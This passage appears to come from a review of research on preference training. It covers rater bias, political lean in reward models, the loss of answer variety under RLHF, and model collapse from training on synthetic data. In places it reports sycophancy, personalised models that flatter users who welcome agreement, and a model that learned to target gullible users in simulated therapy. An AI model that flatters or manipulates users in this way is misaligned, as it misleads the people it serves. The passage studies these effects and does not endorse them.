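A person's ratings may also change with their state of mind. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that annotators who work under pressure, or read distressing material for long periods, may start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Because many annotators share an employer, schedule and material, their preferences could shift in the same direction, and collecting more ratings wouldn't cancel the shift.

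They illustrate the effect with a calculation. If 20% of ratings come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting answer, the overall preference for it rises by 3 points, for instance from 50% to 53%. The reward difference is then about 0.12. With β = 5, a model that was equally likely to give either answer at the start would give the comforting one 65% of the time.

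Shared conditions also make the ratings less informative. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their ratings are only as precise as those of about 48 independent people. This makes the average shift harder to measure, but not larger.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose all these values for illustration and collected no data. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive posts. Little direct evidence covers people who compare chatbot answers. The planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tülu 3 and check whether measures of comforting language work reliably. It would not test whether raters' strain causes such language. To test that, a company would need to compare the same annotators' choices before and after exposure to distressing material. If their preferences stayed the same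 after accounting for differences in the prompts, the hypothesis would be much weaker.

### Pretraining, guidelines and developers' choices

Researchers have found signs of a political lean in language models before the developer adds raters' ratings, and in reward models trained without any political ratings. This suggests that raters may not be the main source of a model's values, because if they were, the lean should appear mostly when the developer adds their ratings.

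Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, then scored them with three open reward models trained on human preferences. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. They then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using everyday and scientific facts and excluding the little political material they found. These models also favoured the left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases. The lean was strong on climate and labour unions, but on taxation both kinds of model favoured the right-leaning statements. The raters' politics can't explain a lean in models that learned only from facts, although differences in writing style may explain some of the lean for one of the four datasets.

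Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that the Pew respondents whom seven open reward models matched most closely were people from the American South and people with less formal education, which a simple left lean does not easily explain. Both studies tested UltraRM and a model from the OpenAssistant project, so the difference probably comes from the method. Fulay and colleagues asked which of two statements scored higher, whereas Elle converted the rewards for all the options into probabilities and compared them with people's answers. If the rewards for a question are close together, the probabilities are nearly even, and the best match will be whichever group is most divided. A reward model could therefore slightly favour left-leaning statements and still match such a group best.

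Pretraining text is one likely source of a model's political lean. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues used language models to classify samples of the training data for three open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.7 to 2.6 times in the pretraining data. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the training data correlated strongly with the models' own (0.88). Most of the models already showed this pattern before fine-tuning, so a lean can exist before any human rating. A correlation over eight issues can't prove that the text caused the lean.

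Pretraining also affects the reward model, because developers normally build it from a pretrained language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preferences, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

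In their own experiments, Christian and colleagues found that preference data narrowed this gap, but largely removing it took about 100,000 comparisons or more. With a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, 100,000 comparisons were not enough. The choice of base model can therefore influence the result through both the starting point for training and the reward.

Developers also choose the examples for supervised fine-tuning. Ceron and colleagues could examine the later training data of only one model, OLMo 3. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones 6.3 to 1 in its fine-tuning data and 4.5 to 1 in its preference data. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced the values of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through training and found that fine-tuning generally set them, while preference training rarely changed them much. Similarly, most of the sycophancy in three other open models was present by the end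 of fine-tuning.

The instructions given to raters also matter. For its hh-rlhf dataset, Anthropic asked raters for the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on each part and tested both on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the one trained on harmlessness. The two parts also contain different kinds of conversation, which may explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that a company's instructions to raters can matter at least as much as its choice of raters.

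Given these findings, ratings are unlikely to be the only source of a model's political lean, or even the main one in the open models. The findings are weaker evidence about commercial models, whose developers may use far more preference data and train on it for longer.

### Panels, disagreement and written principles

The most direct way to make ratings more representative is to recruit a representative panel. This would reduce the risk that a company overlooks a group entirely, as OpenAI nearly did with people over 65. But the company still has to decide which population the panel should represent. A panel matched to the US census would be a poor guide to what users in India or Nigeria want. And if the panel splits 60 to 40 on a question, a model trained in the ordinary way will still give the majority's answer most of the time.

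Another approach is to keep a record of the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that raters disagree about the answer or followed conflicting instructions. The developer can then train the language model on the low end of the range, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike.

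They tested this on the two parts of hh-rlhf combined. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25% of the trick prompts. The best version of the new method reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68% to 66%. The test used two sets of instructions rather than groups of people with different values. On political or personal questions, the same caution could train a model to avoid anything controversial, including information that a minority needs.

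Written principles let a company state openly which values it wants, so people can argue about them before training begins. PRISM's participants each wrote their own principles, and many asked for factual accuracy, professionalism and avoidance of harm. They also rated the importance of specific qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 with little disagreement, but the importance of a model reflecting their values averaged 54, and the answers varied widely. Principles may therefore be easiest to agree on for qualities such as factuality, where there is little conflict to resolve.

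People's stated priorities were also only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer. A model trained on what people say they want could behave quite differently from one trained on their ratings, and the company would have to decide which kind of feedback to trust.

### Personalised rewards

Personalisation avoids some of these conflicts by giving different people different answers. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalisation in *PRISM-X* with 530 of the original PRISM participants, two years after they gave their ratings. Each participant talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. The first had only Meta's standard training, and the second received a description of the participant in its prompt. The researchers trained the third on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. The fourth also learned a separate numerical profile for each participant,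 which it used as extra input when answering that person.

Participants preferred both models trained on PRISM ratings to the other two, but the personalised model was only marginally better than the pooled one. It may have had too little data, since participants had given an average of about 46 ratings each, and some may have changed their minds in the two years since. The pooled model could also adapt somewhat by learning what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like.

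Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same order as real people, but predicted individual choices poorly. Companies therefore can't yet rely on simulated users to find out what a particular person wants.

Training on PRISM ratings also made the models more sycophantic, more likely to seek a relationship with the user, and wordier. This happened with preference training in general, so it isn't evidence that personalisation itself makes sycophancy worse, but there is good reason to expect that it could. Suppose raters as a whole choose agreement with a mistaken user 55% of the time, while one user does so 80% of the time. If the base policy agrees 20% of the time and β = 2, training on the pooled ratings raises agreement to 27%, while training on that user's own ratings raises it to 80%.

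The same method would help someone who values correction. If a user chooses agreement only 20% of the time, training the model on that user's choices would make it agree less than 2% of the time. Personalisation could therefore give the most accurate answers to people who welcome correction and the most flattering ones to people who don't. The model that learned to target gullible users in simulated therapy was an extreme case of this.

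As with public votes, a company could limit the risk by letting individual ratings affect only style. It could also ask people what they want instead of inferring it from their behaviour. Participants in *PRISM-X* favoured methods that asked for their preferences directly over methods that inferred them from demographics or chat history. A user who asks for shorter answers would then get them without the model also learning that the user enjoys being told they are right. Some users would presumably ask for agreement too, and the company would have to decide whether to provide it.

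## Why models trained on preferences give similar answers

Ordinary preference training tends to make a model's answers more alike, whereas personalised training gives different people different answers. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained one version to imitate people's summaries of Reddit posts, then trained another further with RLHF.

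For each of 500 posts, the researchers generated 16 summaries with each version. They measured how many different word sequences the summaries contained, how far apart their meanings were, and how often they contradicted one another. The RLHF version's summaries were much less varied in wording and meaning, though not in how often they contradicted one another. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, so the model had moved towards a common style across posts.

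In return, the RLHF version wrote better summaries, according to GPT-4, which stood in for human judges. Its summaries were better for Reddit posts and also for news articles, which it had not trained on. In a separate test of following instructions, RLHF had its clearest advantage on the most unfamiliar prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues described a trade-off between generalisation (performing well on new kinds of input) and variety. However, they saw no meaningful loss of variety in the instruction test, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. The evidence for the trade-off therefore comes mainly from summaries by small models.

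### Similar answers from different companies

Two years later, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of requests and models in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from WildChat, for things such as slogans, stories and ideas. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and described 25 models in detail, using 50 answers from each model to each request.

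The researchers compared answers using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts have a similarity of 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

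These scores are hard to interpret without a comparison. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Such answers score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, while answers to unrelated requests typically score about 0.11. Between 20% and 32% of the same-request pairs that express different ideas score above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The models therefore repeat ideas, but less than a comparison with unrelated requests would suggest.

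The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the answers from 25 models fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, along with many rarer comparisons. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. The plot had exaggerated the weaver group, but most answers did compare time to a river.

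People also often compare time to a river, but neither study measured how often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.

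Jiang and colleagues also tested whether reward models give similar scores to equally good answers. They had 25 people rate each answer in a set of 50 requests with 15 answers each. The reward models' scores correlated less with the average human rating when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of this drop is expected, since a correlation usually falls when the ratings being compared are close together.

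Even so, small errors between equally good answers can greatly reduce variety, because strong optimisation magnifies small differences in reward.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the ratings themselves favour a narrow range of answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen often, and to find text more believable when it is easy to read. Raters may therefore prefer a conventional answer to an unusual one that is just as good, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias.

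They use the base policy's own probabilities to measure how typical an answer is, because a model trained on a vast amount of text gives higher probabilities to common ways of writing. The reward is then

reward = usefulness + α × ln(base probability)

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the exact solution to the training objective gives

new probability = (base probability)^(1 + α × β) × e^(β × usefulness) / Z

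(The paper uses β for the inverse quantity, so its exponent is 1 + α/β.) If several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. Training then raises each answer's base probability to a power above one and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

For example, suppose a model knows three equally good jokes about coffee and tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α × β = 2, the power is three. The cubes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16. Dividing each cube by this total gives new shares of about 78%, 17% and 5%. The model now tells the most common joke much more often than before, even though people find the other two just as funny.

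To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. Its odds of being rated more helpful rose by 42% to 47% for each standard deviation of difference in typicality, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities.

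Even among equally correct answers, the more typical one may have been clearer or better organised, which would give raters a good reason to prefer it. In a second test, across four datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This also fits the theory, but GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets, so human psychology can't explain the whole effect.

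The estimates of α also can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues based them on the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses that of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, an estimate of 0.57 corresponds to an α of only 0.0057 in the formula, and β would have to be about 350 to produce a power of three. The data are better evidence that the bias exists than that it is strong enough to explain the loss of variety.

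### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no training. The user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. They reason that the most typical response to a request for one joke is the most common joke, while the most typical response to a request for several jokes contains different ones.

The table shows how varied the answers were on average across the models tested, on a scale where 100 is the maximum.

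| Task | One answer at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Human raters also found the answers given with probabilities the most varied. Claude's quality scores were about 1 to 3 points lower than when models were asked for one answer at a time. Larger models gained more variety than smaller ones.

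But much of the improvement came from asking for a list. Asking for five answers without probabilities produced 59% of the gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a similar comparison on simple questions with many possible answers. When models could give up to 100 answers, adding a request for probabilities reduced GPT-4o's coverage of the possible answers from 93% to 87% but raised a small Llama model's coverage from 92% to 94%. A user who wants variety can probably get most of it by asking for several different answers.

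Rewording a request for a single answer also helps. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative prompts for metaphors on 12 topics, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so some of the measured variety may have come from new phrasing.

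These results show that a model can still give many unusual answers after preference training. They don't show why it stops giving them by default, because changing the prompt could bring them back regardless of what made them rare.

Prompting also helps only people who think to do it, unless the company builds the prompt into its product. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several ways to change the training instead. DivPO, for example, selects training examples to keep answers that are both good and rare, while CRPO adds rewards for novelty and surprise. Both need a reliable measure of quality, since an answer may be rare because it is bad.

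### Telling the causes apart

Reward maximisation can reduce variety even if raters have no preference for familiar text. In the coffee example, suppose the joke told 20% of the time is slightly funnier than the others and earns 0.5 more reward. With β = 5 and no typicality bias, that joke's share rises to 75%. Unlike typicality bias, which favours answers that were already common, reward maximisation favours the highest-scoring answers, even if they were rare.

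If all three jokes had the same reward, the exact solution would leave their shares unchanged, but real training may still change them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward naturally leads to collapse, even when several answers are valid. One reason is that a model produces its common answers more often during training, so the updates have more chances to reinforce them.

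Sharpening towards high rewards or common answers does not fully explain why different companies' models give the same answers. The companies may also have trained on much of the same web text, or on text written by one another's models. Jiang and colleagues suggest both as possible explanations but did not test them. Typicality bias could add to the effect, because base models trained on similar text would already assign high probability to similar answers.

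The best evidence on these causes comes from the published training stages of OLMo 3. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares three ways of training the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The Think version learned to reason before answering by imitating text from two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned to answer directly, using examples from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero used only reinforcement learning, with no fine-tuning or preference training.

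The table shows the change in how varied the answers' meanings were, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety, so maximising a reward doesn't always cause a collapse, but it can on particular tasks. On school maths problems, the final stage of reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety from the Instruct version, probably because one method of solving them came to dominate.

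The Think version lost most of its variety before any preference training, while it was imitating the other two models. This is strong evidence that training on model-written text can make answers more alike. If several companies train on text from the same few models, their own models could also become more alike. As with sycophancy, human ratings may still have contributed indirectly.

Karouzos and colleagues found that preference training removed much more variety from the Instruct version than from the Think version, whose answers already varied little. GPT models had judged some of the preference pairs used to train the Instruct version, so the results can't show how much of the loss came from human preferences.

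An older result from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues is harder to explain. In theory, a larger penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model should preserve more of its variety, whether the loss comes from typicality bias or from other differences in reward. But when they increased the penalty, the summaries of each post became less varied. The exact solution evidently predicts some real training runs poorly.

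*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models give answers that are too varied, rather than too uniform, compared with the target they should match, and that fine-tuning can correct either error.

Typicality bias therefore plausibly contributes, but there is little evidence that it is the main cause. To measure its contribution, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same human comparisons, subtract the estimated bias from the reward for one of them, and compare the variety of their answers.

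### What happens to people's own writing

If a model gives many people the same suggestions, their writing may become more alike even though each person decides what to keep. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* describes an experiment in which Padmakumar and He tested this with argumentative essays. Some people wrote alone, some with a base model, and some with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that writing with InstructGPT made different authors' essays less varied.

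*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) recounts a similar effect that Doshi and Hauser found in fiction. Readers judged individual stories more creative when the writers had received ideas from an AI, but those stories were more like one another. Anderson and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT each produced more ideas, but the group's ideas became more similar. ChatGPT had suggested similar ideas to different users.

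Each writer in these experiments had a good reason to accept the help, because the loss of variety appears only when someone compares many people's work. A teacher who reads 30 essays might notice it. The problem depends on how many people use the same model in the same way. If one writer in a hundred asked ChatGPT for a plot, readers would hardly see a difference.

Models can also affect their users' style and opinions. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* cites a study of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made writing simpler and more uniform without changing its core content. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* cites other experiments in which a model steered users towards the viewpoints its output favoured, and moved culturally distinctive writing towards styles better represented in the model's training data.

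Most of these experiments don't isolate the effect of preference training. A model that had lost its variety by imitating other models could affect writers in the same way. The experiments also mostly measured single pieces of writing, so they don't show whether people's writing stays similar after they stop using the model.

### When less variety is an improvement

When a question has one right answer, much of the variety in a base model's answers comes from mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the OLMo 3 base model was right in 56% of attempts and the final Think version in 93%. Both solved nearly all the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Training made the model much more reliable, so a user who asks only once is more likely to get the right answer.

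Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the lost variety came from removing wrong answers and how much from a narrowing among correct ones. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, only 38% of the loss was a narrowing among correct programs, and the rest came from removing wrong ones. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as format requirements, 83% of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. A fall in variety can therefore be mostly an improvement or mostly a real narrowing, depending on the task.

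Variety among correct answers still matters when someone can check several attempts and keep the best. A programmer might run 16 versions of a function and choose the fastest, but this helps little if all 16 work the same way. On the school maths problems, 16 answers from the trained models contained only about as much variety as 1.3 completely different ones.

Contested questions may have no wrong answers to remove. The Think version lost 78% of its variety on prompts from PRISM, the dataset of conversations with people from many countries. When the range of answers to such prompts narrows, fewer people may find their own view represented, which adds to the effect of pooling their ratings.

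Fiction falls somewhere in between. Another model judged the trained versions' stories better than the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but the trained versions' stories varied 63% less in meaning. They also used a wider range of words and phrases than the base model's, so the similarity would be easy to miss when reading a single story. A rater who compares stories two at a time would choose the trained model's almost every time, but wouldn't see that other users receive much the same story.

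## Models trained on the output of earlier models

Training can narrow the range of a single model's answers. If developers then use those answers to train the next model, the narrowing may carry over and get worse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, brought this risk to wide attention. It defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which the output of each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare content. In late collapse, its output looks little like the original data and often varies much less.

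### How rare content disappears

Shumailov and colleagues describe three kinds of error that build up over generations of models. Statistical approximation error comes from learning from a limited sample, which can miss rare content by chance. Functional expressivity error arises when a model can't represent the data, however much of it there is, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best available model even with unlimited data. They consider statistical error the most important, and it can cause collapse on its own.

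Suppose a simple model counts how often each phrase appears in 1,000 samples, then reproduces those proportions. A phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%, chance of being absent from the samples. If it is absent, the model gives it a probability of zero, so it cannot return in any later generation.

If each model trains only on 1,000 samples from the one before, a phrase that appears once in those samples has about a 37% chance of disappearing in the next round and about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten. For a phrase that starts out ten times as common, the chance of disappearing within ten rounds is 18%, and one that starts out a hundred times as common will almost certainly survive. A larger sample would protect these phrases, but any large dataset contains some content that appears only once, and that content has the same 37% chance of disappearing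 in the next round.

The example isolates the effect of sampling. Real language models don't work by counting whole phrases. They can write sentences that weren't in their training data, and they rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so lost content could in principle come back.

Sampling also narrows a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose variance measures how spread out it is. Suppose each generation fits a Gaussian to 100 samples from the previous one by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. This method slightly underestimates the variance, because it measures how far the samples lie from their own average instead of from the true mean. The expected variance falls by 1% each round, and after 100 rounds the share left is

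0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Most runs lose more variance than this average suggests, because a few runs with a large variance pull it up. A typical run keeps only about 13% of its variance. Shumailov and colleagues prove their theorem for a corrected formula that removes the underestimate. With this formula, the expected variance stays the same from round to round, but the variance still shrinks to zero in almost every run. After 100 rounds, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance.

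### The experiment with OPT-125m

Shumailov and colleagues tested OPT-125m, an open language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and had it produce an artificial dataset of the same size. They then fine-tuned the next generation of the model on that dataset and repeated the process.

The researchers measured each generation's perplexity on the original test text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real text.

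In one version of the experiment, later generations trained only on generated text and performed worse. The paper gives the decline as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is hard to reconcile with the starting figure of 34. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined the charts in an earlier version of the paper and found that perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. A rise from 20 to 28 would be 40%, within that range.

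In the other version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, which kept the drop in performance small.

The first model assigned a very high probability to more and more of the generated text, as we would expect if rare content were disappearing. But later generations also produced some text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers tried discouraging repetition, but it didn't help, and perplexity doubled.

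Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which may have made the problem worse. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it discards unusual text before the next model can learn from it. Chatbots more often pick words at random according to their probabilities, which preserves more variety.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

The counting and Gaussian examples both discard all earlier data after each round, but on the web, new text joins the text already there. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares these two arrangements, which researchers call replace and accumulate.

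They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token dataset of simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model generated a new dataset of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it. The table shows the models' loss on test stories. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so lower is again better.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulate | Round 4, replace |
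|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2, low temperature | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Temperature controls how strongly a model favours likely words when it writes. At a low temperature it rarely picks unusual words, which made replacement far more damaging. By the tenth round, the low-temperature model's loss had reached 9.85, a perplexity of about 19,000.

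Loss fell slightly when data accumulated, but this doesn't show that the models learned anything new from synthetic stories, because later models had larger datasets and therefore took more training steps. The researchers also tried replacing the data with a purely synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate. The smallest model's loss still rose to 2.18, so keeping the original stories mattered as well as having more data.

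TinyStories is an easy test, however. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic, and the language is so simple that there are few rare subjects for a model to lose.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analysed linear regression, where they could calculate the error exactly. They start with T examples, each with d input values and a noisy label, and fit a linear model. The model then produces new labels for the same inputs, with fresh noise of variance σ², and the next model learns from them. After n rounds the expected errors are

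replace: n × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

accumulate: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table shows the error as a multiple of its value in the first round.

| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

If each round's data replaces the data before it, every round adds as much error as the first. When the data accumulates instead, the labels from round i make up only 1/i of the data at that point, so their noise shifts the model by 1/i as much. The error depends on the square of this shift, so round i adds only 1/i² as much error as the first round, which shrinks quickly enough for the total to stay bounded. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result to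 many other statistical models.

Models can stop producing rare content even when their error stays bounded. In a test on pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the damage but did not stop it. The models' new pictures still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. The last model could still reproduce glasses when given a picture that contained them.

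### When keeping the data isn't enough

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, came to a much more pessimistic conclusion about mixing real and synthetic data. They also studied regression, but with a single round of training. When the dataset is large compared with the number of inputs, the error is approximately

σ² × d/n + p² × c²

Here n is the total number of examples, p is the share that is synthetic, and c² measures how far the synthetic labels are from the truth. Collecting more data shrinks only the first term, so the error eventually stops falling unless the synthetic share goes to zero.

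Suppose d = 100 and σ² = c² = 1. If 10% of the data is synthetic, the error can't fall below 0.01, and the second term becomes as large as the first at 10,000 examples. If 1% is synthetic, the floor is 0.0001, and the terms become equal only at a million examples. Dohmatob and colleagues mention 1% as a share that can cause collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites 0.1% for the same research. The formula has no threshold, so any fixed share eventually stops the error from falling. But a model that stops improving at a very low error is very different from one that writes about jackrabbits when asked about churches.

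The formula also assumes that the synthetic data stays equally inaccurate as the dataset grows. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' version, the models that produce the labels become more accurate when each round includes more examples. The two results are compatible because accumulation can stop errors from growing over many generations, while a fixed supply of flawed data can still limit how much a larger dataset helps.

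Dohmatob and colleagues tested the idea by training GPT-2 models on simple stories. Adding moderate amounts of synthetic text made the models improve more slowly as training data increased. The researchers expected improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment did not go far enough to show it. When models trained only on synthetic stories, larger models did better than smaller ones below about 10 billion tokens and worse above about 30 billion.

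In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) studied how little real data is needed to avoid collapse when data accumulates. In their setup, each model adds the same number of samples to the dataset, and the next model is trained on all the data so far by maximum likelihood. After 1,000 rounds, only about 0.1% of the data is real. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the latest model still has roughly the error expected from training on the original real sample. The number of samples per round must increase with the total number of rounds, but only very slowly.

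One of these assumptions is smoothness: a small change in a model's parameters makes only a small change in its output. Without it, collapse can happen almost at once. Barzilai and Shamir construct an example in which the real data lies evenly between 0 and 1. The first model is very accurate but gives a tiny probability to numbers between 2 and 3, and in some runs one of its samples falls there. The next model can make that number look extremely probable with a tall, narrow spike, so it moves a large share of its probability there from the real data.

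Barzilai and Shamir consider this example artificial and think neural networks mostly meet their assumptions, at least approximately. But their proof also assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the real data exactly. No language model can do that for human writing, so the proof doesn't cover the expressivity error that Shumailov and colleagues describe.

Sampling at low temperatures may be a more practical danger. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves that if every generation of models samples at a low enough temperature, a single output eventually dominates the dataset, even when the original data stays in it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' low-temperature model showed no sign of this after four rounds of accumulation, but the theorem is about the long run.

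### Eight definitions of collapse

Some of these disagreements are about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, sometimes more than one in the same paper. They then weighted each study by how closely it matched how leading companies train models, and made a forecast.

| What "collapse" means | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | Unlikely |
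| Average error rises at all | None given |
| Average error grows without limit | Unlikely |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | None given |
| Extra data brings smaller gains | Possible |
| Whole types of content vanish or blur together | Some loss, extent unclear |
| Rare content disappears | Some loss, extent unclear |
| The model invents content unlike the real data | None given |

Whether a result counts as model collapse can depend on the definition used. In a 2023 experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same chart as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

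Schaeffer and colleagues criticise the *Nature* paper on similar grounds. The paper's Gaussian theorem shows that the average distance from the original data grows without limit. They attribute this growth to the mean drifting further from its starting point with every round, not to the loss of rare content that the paper emphasises. Both happen, but a remedy for one may not fix the other.

They also calculate that a model that only counts, like the one in the phrase example, would collapse completely after a number of rounds proportional to the size of the dataset. With an estimated quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of complete collapse. This is a good argument against the most dramatic predictions, but some rare content would still disappear in the first round.

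Schaeffer is also a lead author of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so this isn't an outside assessment of the debate. But the main premise is hard to dispute. No company deletes all its human text before training a new model, and Meta increased its training data from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama models to 15 trillion for Llama 3.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes another definition of collapse, based on how likely a single sequence of models is to end up far from the truth. In the Gaussian example, runs kept 37% of their variance on average, but a typical run kept 13%. The typical figure is a better guide to what one company should expect, because a company can't afford to repeat the whole process many times and take the average.

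### How much real data is enough

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves, for a simple model of language, that collapse is certain when every generation trains only on synthetic data. If developers add real data, they can keep later models close to the original distribution by limiting the amount of synthetic data.
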